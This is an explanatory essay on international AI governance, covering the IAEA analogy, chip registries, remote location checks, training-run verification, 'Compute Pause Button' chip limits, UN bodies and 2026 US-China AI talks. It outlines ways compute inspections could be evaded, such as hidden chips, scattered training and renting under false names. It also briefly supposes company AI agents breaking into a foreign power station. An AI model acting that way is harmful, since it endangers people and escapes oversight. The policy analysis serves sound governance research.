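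Belfield says most assessments contradict the last objection, that the IAEA itself has failed. They find it remarkably successful at agreeing standards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance, and 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. Inspections don't fully explain this, since many countries relied on American protection or never wanted a bomb.

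Inspectors caught North Korea cheating, but the governments that received their report did not stop it. In 1992 the inspectors noticed that the country's plutonium samples did not match its declaration, and the next year the board referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency would need a much better record than this to satisfy people who think a single superintelligence could be fatal.

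### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many of them discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress its limits, noting that software is hard to monitor, AI is developing quickly, private companies lead the field, and no event has united governments as the bombing of Hiroshima did. Many writers would therefore combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one.

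Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. People can adapt ideas from nuclear strategy. For example, under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a version of nuclear deterrence, a country that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. Nuclear history also makes ambitious plans easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body.

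That proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, also shows how such an effort can fail. The United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the world's nuclear materials, but the Soviet Union refused. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. It also argues that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

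China could object to a chips agreement run by American allies on the same grounds. An agreement is more likely to last if it also limits American companies, but that is the hardest term to get the US government to accept.

The review probably makes the analogy look somewhat better than it is. Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so people who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to be included. Her more modest point still holds, because learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI is useful too.

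Several works suggest focusing on chips. One of them, a study of how countries verified nuclear treaties, argues that the difficulties with AI could shrink to a level inspectors have handled before. But governments would have to develop the methods in advance.

### Counting the chips

An inspection system would probably begin with a registry. Every advanced AI chip would have its own identity number, and its owners would report each transfer from the factory to the data centre, as well as its eventual destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start with: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would cover fewer than one chip in 400,000, so it would not affect ordinary phones and laptops.

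In one way this is easier than accounting for plutonium. Chips come in whole numbers, so an honest count has no measurement error. Auditors would not have to examine every chip either. If someone has removed 1% of the chips from a large data centre, the chance that a random check of *n* entries in the registry finds at least one missing is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is about 95% when *n* is 300.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy.

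The registry would miss any chips that were never entered in it, just as Iraq's nuclear accounts balanced because they left out undeclared material. A secret chip factory would be hard to build today because it needs machines that very few companies can make. But China is developing its own chip industry, and a count that left out Chinese factories would become less useful every year.

### Registering data centres and checking training

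The next step is to find out where the chips are in use. Owners would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the chip registry, electricity use and satellite images. The United States and the European Union have each required some reporting of this kind, but neither requirement let one country check another. President Joe Biden signed an order in 2023 that required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations.

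Finding out what a data centre is doing is harder. Its chips are busy whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Belfield describes a proposal to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip can answer in time, but one that is secretly working may not. This keeps the company's data private, but the inspector still can't tell what a busy chip is working on.

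Developers could also keep a tamper-proof record of each stage of a training run. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stages and check whether they got the same result. This is promising for declared runs. But undeclared runs may be hard to detect, because during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which from outside looks a lot like serving customers.

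Some researchers propose building the limits into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that stop after a set number of operations, work only in a fixed group, or need a licence to continue. The paper calls the whole system a "Compute Pause Button", and one of its authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. According to the paper, not all of these mechanisms are ready, particularly those that need hardware changes.

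If chips need permission to keep running, whoever controls the permissions, or a hacker, could shut down another country's hospitals and banks. China is unlikely to buy chips that the US government can switch off. Requiring both governments' consent to keep the chips running would be fairer, but either government could then threaten to shut down the other's computers by withholding consent.

| Step | What already exists | What is missing |
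|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Export controls and companies' own sales records | A shared international registry |
| Checking their location | Methods for timing replies | A duty to use them on every advanced chip |
| Registering data centres | Some national reporting rules, satellite images | International inspectors with a right of entry |
| Checking training runs | Research proposals | A tested method that rival states both trust |
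| Limits built into chips | Some basic security features | Secure hardware designed for this purpose |

### When a smaller run is enough

An AI inspector would have to look for smaller amounts of computing each year, because the amount needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, will still be about eight kilograms in ten years.

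For their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, is 10,000 times as large, so it would take 160,000 of the chips for a week, or about 11,200 for 100 days. Someone who had hidden 1,000 chips would need just over three years.

At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assumed, an equally capable model would take a ninth of the computing after two years, and the same 1,000 hidden chips could train it in

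1,120 / 9 ≈ 124 days,

or about four months. An inspector who could safely ignore a thousand missing chips today could not ignore them then.

A regulator can lower the threshold to compensate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's abilities with less computing. The European Commission can already change its own threshold without a new law. But each reduction brings in more companies and universities, and eventually there may be too many for an agency to inspect.

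Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small data centres, each of which could be too small to register even if together they exceeded the limit. A registry of who owned every chip would still show the total, so it would be more reliable than a list of large data centres. It would help less if the developer rented the chips from many owners under false names.

Belfield admits that his plans would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or training across scattered sites became practical. Chip inspections therefore look better suited to a slowdown of a few years than to a ban lasting decades, unless governments also restrict research into more efficient methods, as Scher and colleagues propose.

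### What the United Nations has agreed

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, supported creating an AI watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Global Digital Compact, which the UN's members adopted in September 2024, does not mention such an agency. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, explains that the compact instead asked Guterres to propose an office to coordinate the UN's own work on AI. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, now sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA.

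He also doubts that the UN is well suited to the job, because its members are governments, while private companies build most of the important models. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, was not binding and only encouraged companies to obey the law. The IAEA avoided much of this difficulty because governments controlled most early nuclear work.

The Compact did lead to two smaller institutions, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and governments discuss it at a yearly Global Dialogue. Like the UN's climate panel, the scientific panel can warn governments of a danger, but it has no power to inspect laboratories.

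By September 2026, AI had become one of the main subjects at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that it came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the scientific panel warned that week that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Aguirre also reports that Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech.

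On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of advanced AI. At the meeting, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for international cooperation and common testing standards. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that such discussions "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Under the nuclear model, the Security Council would have to punish countries that broke the rules, and the United States and China could each veto a penalty.

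The declaration by the 22 countries therefore matters more as a sign of where cooperation might begin. These countries don't need American permission to agree on common tests or to keep untested models out of their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, urges every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. If enough countries used the same requirements, the result would be close to what Trager and co-authors proposed, though it would not cover models kept inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

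### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started talking directly. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the two countries' first official AI talks since Trump returned to office. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

Both governments published the results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The White House announced the same two steps but gave the dialogue a different name, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to CBS News'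 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's list still calls the technology AI.

Officials have since spoken of wider agreements. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. His ministry's list does not include that promise.

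Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

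| Subject | What the two countries agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Both governments' written accounts |
| AI incidents | To set up a communication channel | Both governments' written accounts |
| Terminology | To use "super intelligence" | White House account only |
| Misuse of AI | To prevent it together | Wang Yi's spoken account |
| Military decisions | To keep humans involved | Bessent's television interview |

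Even the written promises are not a treaty, and neither country has agreed to limit its models or let in inspectors. The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the company would have to notice the breach and tell its own government in time, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the one at Hugging Face.

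Cold War arms control is a hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war, and by 1968 they had agreed on the NPT. But they did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by which time they had been photographing those sites from space for more than 25 years. Satellite photographs cannot show what a data centre is training, so they would be less useful for checking an agreement on AI.
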